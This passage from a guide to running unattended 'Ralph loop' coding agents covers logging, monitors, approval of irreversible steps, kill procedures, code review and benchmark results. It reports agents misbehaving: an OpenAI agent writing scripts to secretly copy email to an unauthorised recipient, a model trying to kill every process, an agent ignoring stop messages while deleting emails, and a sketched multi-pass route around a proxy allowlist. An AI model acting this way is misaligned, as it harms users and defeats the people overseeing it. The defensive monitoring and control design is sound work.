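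The third argument is that a fresh start may stop a bad line of reasoning from building up. Researchers have tested part of this. Sinha and colleagues showed that a history full of errors makes some models less accurate at arithmetic, but they didn't test whether agents respect limits. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It published no figures for this and didn't test restarting the models.

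A case disclosed in November is a reason not to rely on restarts. Hindustan Times reports that after its context was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection. The case shows that an agent can misbehave soon after a reset, though not that the reset was the cause.

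An agent that starts fresh can also retry an action that a user or classifier has already blocked, if nobody wrote that down. No published experiment appears to have compared scope violations in a Ralph loop with those in one long session.

### Watching the run

Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent works. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent of turns, which Anthropic takes as evidence of active monitoring. The Decoder points out that even experienced users do not intervene in more than 90 percent of turns.

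These figures come from interactive sessions, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In January 2026, even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 45 minutes. Someone who runs a loop overnight isn't there to interrupt it, so some of the monitoring has to be built into the setup.

It starts with a log of what each agent did. Claude Code's `--verbose --output-format stream-json` options make a `-p` run print its messages and tool calls as they happen, not only its final answer. With those options in `loop.sh`, the photo program's container can send its output to a file on the person's computer:

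```
docker run --name photo-run --network loop-net \
    --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy:3128 \
    --env-file loop.env \
    photo-loop ./loop.sh build 20 | tee -a ~/logs/photo-run.jsonl
```

`tee` displays the output and adds it to the log file. The container shares no folders with the computer, so the agent can't edit the log. It could still stop the output or print misleading lines, so the proxy should keep its own record of network requests. The log may also contain secrets that the agent printed, so it needs protection.

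A log helps only if somebody or something reads it. A simple program can look for warning signs and send a message to the person's phone:

| Signal | Harmless explanation | More worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests to blocked addresses | The allowlist lacks a documentation site | An agent is looking for another way out |
| Searches for keys or passwords | An agent is debugging a login | An agent wants more access |
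| Changes to the prompt or the checks | An agent is correcting a mistake | An agent is weakening a limit |
| Several passes on the same item | The fault is hard to find | Only forbidden routes are left |
| No output for an hour | The tests are slow | The logging has stopped |

Rules like these check single events and can miss a problem that develops over several steps. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of a model's actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

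In a Ralph loop, the monitor also has to follow the work from one pass to the next. For example, the agent on the third pass might note that the proxy blocks a website. The agent on the fifth might add a library from a stranger's GitHub repository to the project, and the agent on the sixth might install it and use it to fetch copies of the blocked pages. Each step could look normal on its own, but together they get around the allowlist. A reviewing model should therefore see recent changes to the plan and notes as well as the current log. It should run outside the container and be able only to pause the loop and send an alert.

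OpenAI tested its safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The test is encouraging, but it provides little evidence of how often such a monitor would fail, because OpenAI gives no detection rate and the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays.

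A false alarm at night can leave the loop idle until morning. A monitor that wrongly pauses 2 percent of passes will interrupt about a third of 20-pass runs. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. For a small program in a tight sandbox, it may be better to pause only for serious signals and report the rest in the morning.

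### Approval for irreversible steps

A loop can run without routine approvals and still require a person's approval for the few actions that are hard to undo. If a loop made 1,200 tool calls over 20 passes and 0.8 percent were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a person would review about ten. A Ralph loop in a container should need fewer approvals, because it mostly edits files and runs tests.

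These approvals don't have to stop the loop. An agent that needs approval to publish a release can write a request in `APPROVALS.md` and work on another item. The request should include the exact action, the reason for it, and what would happen if it went wrong. In the morning, the person rejects the request or carries out the action with credentials the agent doesn't have. A short written request may also get more attention than a permission prompt, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands.

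The prompt has to define waiting for approval as an acceptable result. Otherwise an unfinished item gives each new agent a reason to look for a way around the person who must approve it. The prompt should also include an instruction to record refusals, so that later agents don't repeat the request in different words. If every remaining item needs a decision, the loop should stop and report that it is blocked.

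Published loops rarely rely on a person as the main check. Of the fifty loops classified in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, only one did. This can be reasonable, because a test is often better than a person at judging whether code works. But a test can't establish whether an agent should delete customer data or contact a stranger, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

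### Stopping the run

Telling an agent to stop may not work. Yue sent OpenClaw several messages from her phone while it was deleting her emails, but it kept going until she ran to her computer. The method for halting a run should therefore work even if the agent ignores instructions.

In a Ralph loop, killing the agent isn't enough either, because the script may start another one. For the photo program, the person should stop the whole container:

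```
docker stop photo-run
```

The earlier `docker run` command included `--rm`, which deletes the container when it stops. The version above omits it so that the agent's files remain available for inspection. If the person isn't sure whether an alert is serious, they can run `docker pause photo-run` to freeze every process in the container while they read the log.

Neither command affects anything the agent has started elsewhere, such as a rented server or a workflow on GitHub, so the person also has to revoke the loop's credentials and check those services. They should try the whole procedure before the first overnight run, preferably from the phone that will receive the alerts.

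### Who is responsible

Every unattended loop needs a named person who chooses its permissions, receives its alerts and can stop it. If several people share a loop, one of them should be responsible for it each night. Serious alerts should pause the loop automatically, because that person may be asleep.

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* calls liability for damage caused by agents a legal grey area that could involve the model's developer, the infrastructure provider, the organisation using the agent and the end user. But Evgeny Zaretskov, the security chief of the software company SOFTSWISS, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent", since the organisation chose the system and decided what authority to give it.

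The responsible person should also record enough to explain an incident. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* covers an analysis by the security company Manifold of 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The median delay between the first action and its disclosure was 70 days. The cause was fully disclosed in only 24 percent of the incidents, and the exact model and version were disclosed in only 12 percent.

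Most of this information is easy to save at the start of a Ralph loop run. The prompt and specifications are already in git, so the person only has to add the model version, permission settings, allowlist and a list of the credentials the agent can use, without the secrets themselves. If a vendor changes the model during a project, the record will show which passes ran on which version.

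## Reviewing the code the loop leaves behind

A successful overnight run of a Ralph loop produces a series of commits that passed every check. The code does what the tests require, but it may still be unsafe or hard to change.

### What passing code can still get wrong

Suppose the agents on the photo program have finished every item. A reviewer finds two functions that compare photos, `same_photo` and `is_duplicate`. A later agent wrote the second because its search missed the first. Both functions work, so no test fails. But if the user changes the definition of a duplicate, an agent may update only one of them, and the program will then apply two different rules.

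Needless defensive code builds up in a similar way. Suppose the program crashes because some photos have no date. One agent makes the function that picks the oldest copy treat a missing date as today's. The next notices an odd result and adds a check somewhere else, and another adds code that ignores the error. It would be better to give every photo a date when the program first reads it, but each agent saw only the failure it was fixing. Ronacher considers this typical of current models and thinks loops amplify it, because every pass can add another small defence. These additions make the program look more robust but also make it harder to understand.

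Functions also grow, because a new agent that finds one that almost does what it needs adds a branch to it. Reorganising the function would mean reading all the code that depends on it. A security flaw can arise when one agent makes an assumption that the next doesn't know about. For example, the function that moves a photo might rely on other code to check that the destination is inside `duplicates/`. If a later agent lets users choose the destination and calls the function directly, the program could overwrite files anywhere. Tests with ordinary folder names would still pass.

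On AI Engineer's panel, Pstrucha said that Sentry's automated security checks had found real problems that human reviewers missed. He estimated that the checks cost about $5 per pull request (a proposed change submitted for review). He also finds that agents keep adding to a project unless someone stops them. Each unrequested feature can look sensible when an agent adds it, and agents have no memory of how many others came before.

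Human programmers make all these mistakes too, but someone who wrote a function last week usually remembers that it exists.

### How code changes as agents extend it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this build-up under conditions close to a Ralph loop. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent receives a new specification and extends its own earlier code. It starts in a fresh container without the previous conversation, so only the files carry over. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has a lot to rewrite.

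The agents in the benchmark couldn't see the tests or the later specifications, whereas agents in a Ralph loop can usually read the whole specification from the start. Both restrictions probably make the benchmark harder than a well-prepared loop.

Orlanski and colleagues scored the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

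```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Complexity here is roughly one plus the number of decisions in the function, such as `if` statements and loops. Suppose the photo program's largest function has a complexity of 9 and 36 lines, which gives it a mass of 54. The other functions have a combined mass of 46. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is zero. An agent then adds three decisions and 13 lines to the large function, which raises its complexity to 12 and its mass to 84. Erosion jumps to 65 percent (84/130). Because the score for a single small program can change this abruptly, averages over many runs are more informative.

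Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines, with nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options. No model solved a whole problem. These are the results for some of the models, with a set of open-source Python projects for comparison:

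| | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 473 open-source projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Ronacher wrote in June that he saw very little progress in code quality and perhaps some decline. The Opus models fit that impression, although the differences between them are small. But the GPT models' code became much less eroded and less verbose. All of these models are older than the Claude 5.5 models that Ghosh tested for cheating, so newer ones may do better.

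The comparison with open-source projects is rough. Most of those projects are mature, while the agents' programs are new and small, so one large function can dominate a program's score. Orlanski and colleagues also based some of their 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, which may inflate the agents' verbosity scores. Still, erosion rose over time in only 53 percent of the open-source projects.

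A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid helped a lot at first. It reduced GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the open-source projects, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of checkpoints where GPT 5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, and in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Such a list is worth trying in a Ralph prompt's standing rules if the person running the loop watches whether the agents finish less work.

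None of this shows that eroded code makes the next task harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from the agent's own. The agent, task and tests were the same both times, so any difference came from the inherited code.

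Across 1,996 such pairs, with five coding systems and two models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. The main cause was faults left over from earlier tasks. In one case, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote faulty logic for the first task, reused it in the second and failed both. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' version.

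Two-thirds of the code bases that agents inherited from their own earlier work already failed tests from earlier changes. Agents that started from one of these passed all the tests on only 1.9 percent of tasks. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), so working from their own code put them at no measurable disadvantage.

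For a Ralph loop, this makes undetected regressions a more urgent problem than untidy code. But the experiment can't rule out a slow build-up over hundreds of passes. Three changes are very few compared with a night of passes, the developers' versions had a median of only 17 lines, and people had designed the projects.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of longer periods. The researchers will have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, then compare how quickly maintenance problems accumulate over successive releases. They have not published results.

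### Who has to understand the code

Ronacher objects to loops for reasons beyond code quality. He wants to be able to explain what his software does, under pressure or in a discussion, without first asking a machine. He also worries about what happens to a team that needs the best models to maintain its code if their price rises or trade restrictions cut off access.

Huntley wants to hand much of the maintenance to agents. In Aviator's *Dark Factories, Cargo Cult AI, and Drunk Agents with Geoffrey Huntley* (2026), he predicts that maintainability will come to mean "maintainability by the agent" rather than by a team of people. An agent could, for instance, upgrade a whole code base overnight or keep a description of the architecture up to date. In *everything is a ralph loop*, he describes his job as programming the loop.

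He still thinks messy code does harm, though. Like Pocock, he says agents copy the bad patterns they find, and he doesn't expect the next model to fix this. In January he said he no longer reviewed code in his personal research setup. By June he was starting the day by reading code again and looking for ways to prevent whole classes of faults.

Pan and colleagues' results support Huntley, at least over short sequences in which the inherited code passes its tests. SlopCodeBench supports Ronacher's description of what agents write. Neither study had people explain or repair the code, so neither tests what Ronacher cares about most.

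The evidence on how AI help affects code quality is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment, *Echoes of AI*, in which developers who took over code written with AI help showed no maintainability penalty. But people had helped write that code, whereas a Ralph loop runs unsupervised. The paper also cites an earlier study of the Cursor editor in open-source projects, which found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality.

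How much human understanding a project needs depends on what happens when an agent can't fix it. If nobody understands the photo program, its owner can rebuild it from a one-page specification. A company whose payment system fails needs somebody who can find the fault even if the agent's explanation is wrong. Huntley also wants people to discuss changes to billing and database structure, so the practical disagreement is mostly about other changes. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) recommends a middle position, in which people build and manage the loop rather than inspect every line or leave the agents alone.

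### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Anyone who does want to read the code soon runs out of time. He and colleagues studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

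The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

This didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. The company merged 85 percent of pull requests, compared with 91 percent before, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share of reverts fell slightly. But a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers approve changes without comment, and a team reverts a change only after noticing a problem. He and colleagues note that neither figure measures maintainability.

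The doubling isn't all due to AI either. The study's main estimate is that adopting AI and using it over time raised output by 46 percent. Two other statistical methods estimated the average gain from adoption at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the usual 5 percent level. The initial gain after adoption was also much larger in newer repositories than in those from before 2022, for which the gain wasn't statistically significant.

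The developers in the study used Cursor and Claude Code for their own work and submitted the results under their own names. They weren't running unattended loops, so the merge and revert rates don't show whether a loop's code is good. The reviewing problem still applies to loops, because a loop can produce changes while the reviewer sleeps. If a loop made 20 changes a night and each took 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. A person with one hour a day would review three, and after five nights 85 would be waiting.

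Under that pressure, people tend to skip the review, even though a pull request that looks polished can still contain important mistakes. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help closed without any explicit review. Automatic reviewers can do some of the work, but Dex said on the panel that he hadn't seen convincing evidence that they solve the problem.

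### A review procedure

The simplest way to keep up with reviewing is to have the loop produce less code. Dex would rather wake up to one small refactor than to none or to fifty. A person with an hour for review could limit the photo program's loop to three passes a night, even if the budget allows twenty.

Each change should also be separate, so that the person can reject one without losing the others. Apache, the open-source foundation, does this in a Ralph-style script for its Airflow Steward project. Before each building pass, the script returns to the main branch, and the agent creates a new branch for a single item. The script never pushes code or opens a pull request, and it blocks the agent's commands for doing either. Instead, it prints the push command for a person to run. If an agent commits to the main branch by mistake, the loop stops.

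This design left finished work only on local branches, so each new agent would see the same item at the top of the plan and build it again, possibly forever. The script therefore adds to every prompt a list of local branches and open pull requests, with an instruction to treat them as work already under way.

Separate branches work best when the items don't depend on each other. An agent working on the photo program's grouping code needs the code that lists the photos, which won't be on the main branch until a person merges it. Two agents that start from the main branch may also write the same helper function, so a reviewer should compare the night's branches with one another as well as with the main code.

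The review itself can start with a fresh build. The reviewer copies the branch into a new container, installs only the packages the project lists, and runs the build and tests there. This catches code that worked overnight only because an agent had installed something by hand or left behind a file that git ignores. Two commands then show where to look, here for a branch called `dry-run`:

```
git diff --stat main...dry-run
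git diff main...dry-run -- tests specs AGENT.md pyproject.toml
```

The first command lists the files that changed and how much each one changed. An option that only prints planned moves shouldn't need changes in fourteen files. The second command shows edits to the tests, specifications, notes and list of packages. The reviewer should always read these edits because they affect how later agents work and what counts as correct.

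Next, the reviewer tries the program on files the agents never saw. For the photo program, a copy of a real photo folder is enough. If the agents tested only with PNG files, as in the earlier example, a single JPEG could reveal the mistake.

If there are too many changes to read, the reviewer should read all the risky ones, such as those that delete files, handle passwords or alter stored data, and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 5 of 50 low-risk changes have a serious fault. A random sample of 10 has a 69 percent chance of including at least one of them, but on average it will include only one of the five. Sampling can therefore reveal that a batch is bad, but it misses too many faults to make the batch safe to merge. If the sample contains a serious fault, the reviewer should read the rest or reject the batch.

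A change is ready to merge if it does what the item describes, passes the unseen tests, and the reviewer can explain how it works. If the idea is right but the code conflicts with newer work or duplicates an existing function, it is often easier to correct the prompt or specification and run the pass again. At the prices in the earlier cost example, a pass costs about $2.40, much less than an hour of a programmer's time. But the new pass will write different code, so the reviewer has to start again.

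Some code is useful even if nobody merges it. Pstrucha uses agents to build quick prototypes of possible Sentry products. If one looks promising, he reads the code, writes down what the team wants, and starts again more carefully.

With a script like Apache's, the person also has to clean up after rejecting a change. While the rejected branch exists, later agents will treat the item as already built and skip it. If the person wants another attempt, deleting the branch makes the item available again. To drop the feature altogether, they also have to remove it from the plan and the specifications, or another agent may build it the following night.

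## What loops have built and how they compare with other methods

Most public evidence of what Ralph loops can build comes from people describing their own projects. Huntley's programming language CURSED is the best known of these. Controlled comparisons with other methods are newer, and the most detailed one is easy to misread.

### CURSED

In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Huntley says CURSED began with a single request for a language like Google's Go, "but all the lexical keywords are swapped so they're Gen Z slang". Claude was free to add anything else. In CURSED, `slay` declares a function, `ready` means "if", and `damn` returns a value.

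Building the compiler took more than a one-sentence prompt. By July 2025 the project had a folder of specifications and long prompts for planning and building, and Huntley was correcting the loop as it ran. He had never written a compiler himself, but he expects the remaining problems to need "skilled operators" who know about compilers, not Claude working unattended.

After three months, the compiler could run a program directly or turn it into an executable file for macOS, Linux or Windows. It creates these files with LLVM, an existing toolkit that generates machine code, so the agents didn't have to write that difficult part. According to Dex, the loop wrote the compiler first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig. Huntley calls the project cheap but doesn't say how much it cost.

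Much of the evidence that the compiler works consists of example programs. Willison, in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, mentions at least 17 that solve problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Such programs are short and use only a small part of a language. The one in Huntley's post uses `struct`, `null` and `//`, although his own list of keywords has `squad`, `nah` and `fr fr` instead. The compiler may accept both forms, in which case the list is incomplete.

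Huntley also acknowledges that the editor extensions are half finished, many packages in the standard library are incomplete, and "there's still a lot to be fixed". It is unclear whether CURSED has a compiler written in CURSED itself. Dex writes that it does, but Huntley's launch post describes this as continuing work. A compiler that partly works would fit both accounts.

Huntley wanted "indisputable proof" that AI can create a new programming language and write programs in it, even though the language isn't in the model's training data. CURSED is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second, because it works mostly like Go, and a model that can write Go mainly has to learn new words. Huntley still suggests that contributors prompt the agent to think "extra extra hard" when writing the standard library, because its code may be invalid.

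### Overnight ports

In August 2025, Dex and three other developers built RepoMirror at a hackathon. In *repomirror*, yonom, dexhorthy and colleagues describe it as a tool for transforming code repositories and credit Huntley's technique as the inspiration. The tool restarts Claude Code with the same prompt, and the agent keeps notes in the `.agent/` folder. The existing program serves as most of the specification.

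According to *RepoMirror* (2026), the loops ported six code bases overnight, made about 1,100 commits and cost roughly $800. A discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), quotes the team's estimate of about $10.50 an hour for each agent running Claude Sonnet. At that rate, $800 pays for about 76 hours of agent time, or an average of nearly 13 hours for each code base.

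Each commit therefore cost about 73 cents, but this figure is a poor measure of the work's value. The agents committed after every file change, so a large number of commits was almost inevitable. A port succeeds only if the new program behaves like the old one.

The team also found that a prompt of 103 words worked better than one of about 1,500. They observed this over one weekend without a controlled test, and it may not apply to other kinds of work. A port needs few instructions because the old code already contains the requirements. Huntley's building prompt for CURSED, which had no old program to copy, is several times longer than the 103-word prompt.

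The agents sometimes stopped themselves when they were stuck, and *RepoMirror* recommends letting them. In a bare `while` loop, however, stopping ends only the current pass.

A skeptical commenter in the Hacker News discussion *We put a coding agent in a while loop* predicted a new kind of job for software engineers, a cross between maintaining old code and "toxic site cleanup". One night's work can't test this long-term prediction.

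GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, uses a loop called Autoloop for a longer port. Its agents are rewriting pandas, a Python library for data analysis, in TypeScript. One loop adds features one by one and rejects any change that breaks an existing test. This prevents regressions, but only in behaviour that the tests cover.

Another of its loops is meant to make sorting faster. It divides the new version's running time by that of pandas, so a result below 1 means the new version is faster. The agents try different families of sorting methods and keep several under consideration, so that one early success doesn't end the search. The loop must also check that the data comes out in the right order.

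### A C compiler built by parallel agents

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how a team of Claude agents had built a C compiler. The agents ran in restart loops like Huntley's, but several worked on the same project at once.

Huntley had advised against running agents in parallel. He runs one process in one repository. He compares teams of agents to microservices, small programs that run separately and exchange messages, and expects "a red hot mess" if those programs are also unpredictable. Carlini's project suggests that parallel agents can work with strong checks, because the checks quickly catch a broken change, whichever agent made it.

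In the independent SpecBench tests, the compiler was good at translating valid programs, which the agents' main test suite measured, but unreliable at rejecting invalid ones.

C is also an unusually favourable choice because it has a detailed public standard, large collections of test programs, and existing compilers whose output agents can compare with their own. A company's new billing system has none of these, so the compiler is weak evidence of how well a loop would build one.

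The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in July 2026 also used many agents, but people supervised them. The port is therefore evidence for multi-agent programming in general, and only indirectly for running a loop without supervision.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has a more rigorous test of rebuilding whole programs, called MirrorCode. The model has no access to the internet or the original code, and some of the tests are hidden from it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go. Epoch believes the hardest MirrorCode tasks would take a human engineer months without AI. This makes the large published projects more believable, but MirrorCode doesn't compare kinds of loop, so it can't show whether restarting the agent helps.

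### A selected sample

People are more likely to write about a loop that built a compiler than about one that broke its own tests. If one loop in five succeeds, and people publish half of the successes and 5 percent of the failures, then 71 percent of published loops will be successes, compared with 20 percent of all loops. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this is likely whenever publishing is voluntary.

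Dex is unusual in having also published failures that a list of what loops have shipped would omit, including the productivity tool built from bad specifications and the six-hour clean-up that his team never merged.

Claims about loops in companies have the same weakness. Lulla and colleagues collected several in their review of practitioners' writing. An engineer at the payments company Stripe said on a podcast that its internal agents produce about 1,300 pull requests a week. Osmani reported that Mozilla had used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in one month. Lulla and colleagues know of no published study or dataset that supports either figure. Both figures also count output without giving the number of failed attempts.

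### How LoopsBench works

A benchmark avoids this problem by counting every task, including those the agent fails. *LoopsBench*, by researchers at Microsoft and three universities, has 112 tasks in eight programming languages. Of these, 57 are university programming projects and 29 are sequences of changes to open-source projects. The other 26 come from series of research papers in which each method builds on an earlier one.

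*LoopsBench* divides every task into units with their own tests and records which units depend on which in a dependency graph. In the photo program, for example, the agent has to list the photos before it can group identical ones, so the tests for grouping would count only after the listing tests had passed.

The listing tests would still count, so if the agent broke the listing code while working on the grouping, the benchmark would record a regression. A task is resolved only if every test passes at the end.

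The agent can read all the requirements and tests from the start and work on them in any order. It can't see which tests currently count, its score, or the reference solution. The benchmark copies the agent's files at intervals and tests them in a separate container, so the agent can keep working during testing.

One of the tasks comes from nine pull requests merged over 4.2 months. It has 12 units and 18 dependencies, and the longest chain is six units. During one recorded run, the benchmark tested the code 31 times and found two regressions, one of which the agent later fixed.

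Success depends heavily on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, without restarts, resolved 14 of the 57 university projects and 4 of the 26 research tasks, but only 1 of the 29 sequences from open-source projects. The 13 other combinations of model and agent in the comparison resolved none of the 29. This fits Huntley's advice to use loops for new projects, although the open-source sequences were also larger than most of the other tasks.

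### What restarting added

For each combination, *LoopsBench* reports one result for a single run and another with "outer continuation". With continuation, the benchmark works out what remains to be done after the agent stops and starts a fresh session on the same files, for three rounds by default. This is close to a Ralph loop with a low pass limit and an automatically updated plan.

| Model and agent | Tasks resolved in a single run | Tasks resolved with restarts |
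|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Codex | 6 (5.36%) | 9 (8.04%) |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 11 (9.82%) | 15 (13.39%) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16 (14.29%) | 24 (21.43%) |
| Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | 5 (4.46%) | 8 (7.14%) |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 14 (12.50%) | 20 (17.86%) |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 19 (16.96%) | 28 (25.00%) |

Restarts increased the number of tasks resolved by every model in the table, with gains of 36 to 60 percent. The newer models gained proportionally about as much as the older ones. This suggests that restarting does more than make up for the weaknesses of 2025 models, because otherwise its benefit should have shrunk with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

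This doesn't prove that an empty context window was the cause. Restarts also give an agent another chance at tasks it had abandoned, and it might have done just as well if prompted to continue in the same session. *LoopsBench* doesn't include that comparison for these runs.

On large tasks, an agent seems to gain more from continuing its earlier work than from starting again with an empty project. Restarting on the same files added nine resolved tasks. When Opus 4.7 had three separate trials with restarts, and a task counted as resolved if any trial succeeded, the total rose only from 28 to 30. The two gains aren't fully comparable, because the tasks left after the first trial were harder on average.

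Even the best result leaves three-quarters of the tasks unresolved, though the agents partly completed many of them. With restarts, Opus 4.7 passed an average of 53 percent of the tests that had begun to count, compared with 41 percent without them.

### Ralph, goal modes and workflows

A separate part of *LoopsBench* compares four kinds of loop. One is Claude Code's dynamic workflows, in which a coordinating agent gives pieces of the work to other agents, each with its own smaller context.

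| Loop | Model | Tasks resolved | Contexts per run | Regressions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph | Opus 4.7 | 8 of 102 (7.84%) | 13.24 | 0.17 |
| Claude Code goal mode | Opus 4.6 | 18 of 102 (17.65%) | 34.69 | 0.13 |
| Codex goal mode | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 102 (20.59%) | 32.76 | 0.34 |
| Dynamic workflows | Opus 4.8 | 27 of 112 (24.11%) | 97.96 | 0.36 |

The model names in the table come from the names of the recorded runs. An agent starts with one context and gets a new one after each restart or compaction.

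Ralph appeared to do much worse than the others, but each kind of loop used a different model, and the researchers warn that this is not a controlled comparison of causes. Dynamic workflows had the newest Claude model, which could explain part of their lead. The choice of model can't explain why Ralph did worse than Claude Code's goal mode, because Ralph had the newer model.

The results for dynamic workflows also include ten extra tasks. If dynamic workflows resolved all ten, their score on the other 102 was 16.67 percent, below both goal modes. If they resolved none, it was 26.47 percent. Ralph's results lack these ten tasks, but resolving all of them would only have raised its score to 16.07 percent, which is what Claude Code's goal mode would have scored if it had failed all ten.

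Each kind of loop had only one run, so the results also depend partly on chance. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 4 to 15 percent for Ralph and 11 to 26 percent for Claude Code's goal mode.

The more serious difficulty is that Ralph's result doesn't fit the benchmark's other findings. The same model, Opus 4.7, resolved 16.96 percent of the tasks in a single run of Claude Code and 25 percent when the benchmark restarted it on the same files. The Ralph run also restarted the agent on the same files, yet resolved less than half as many tasks as the single run. Restarting is therefore very unlikely to be the reason, and something else about this version of the loop, such as its software, time limits or how it ended, probably held it back.

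Huntley's design replaces the context more often than most, because each pass is supposed to handle one item and then exit. Here, however, Ralph used the fewest contexts. Its sessions also included compactions, so some may have been much longer than Huntley recommends. The run may therefore be poor evidence of how a loop that does one small item per pass performs.

Across the two parts of *LoopsBench*, restarting an ordinary agent did about as well as using the more elaborate built-in methods. Dynamic workflows with Opus 4.8 resolved 27 of 112 tasks, while Opus 4.7 in ordinary Claude Code with restarts resolved 28. With GPT-5.5, Codex's goal mode resolved 20.59 percent of tasks, and ordinary Codex with restarts resolved 21.43 percent.

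This comparison is also flawed, because the runs took place separately and the records for dynamic workflows show that the benchmark restarted those runs too. It is still a good reason not to choose a goal mode or a workflow over a Ralph loop because of the 7.84 percent alone, but it gives little reason to choose a Ralph loop.

The appendix is also unclear about what the count of 97.96 contexts for dynamic workflows includes. One part says it includes the worker agents' contexts, but another says it describes only the top level and that the records don't cover every worker. Either way, the benchmark can't show whether smaller contexts caused the higher score.

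These scores will soon be out of date. Codex with restarts scored 8.04 percent with GPT-5 and 21.43 percent with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later. The newest model in the comparison is Opus 4.8, but Ghosh's experiments on cheating have already used the newer Claude 5.5 models. A newer model could change the ranking as well as the scores, for example if it coordinated other agents better or wrote more reliable notes.

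### Plans, patches and regressions

In one set of runs, the researchers required each agent to write a plan before changing any code, then compared the dependencies in the plan with those in the benchmark's graph. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 if the plan contains exactly the right dependencies and falls if it misses some or adds false ones.

| Agent | Plan score (F1) | Length of changes compared with the reference | Tests written per task | Regression rate |
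|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.71 | 1.58 times | 28 | 7.11% |
| Codex | 0.67 | 1.71 times | 24 | 4.83% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.58 | 1.83 times | 22 | 6.91% |
| OpenHands | 0.39 | 2.31 times | 16 | 2.46% |
| SWE-agent | 0.37 | 2.36 times | 15 | 2.18% |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.27 | 2.54 times | 11 | 0.24% |

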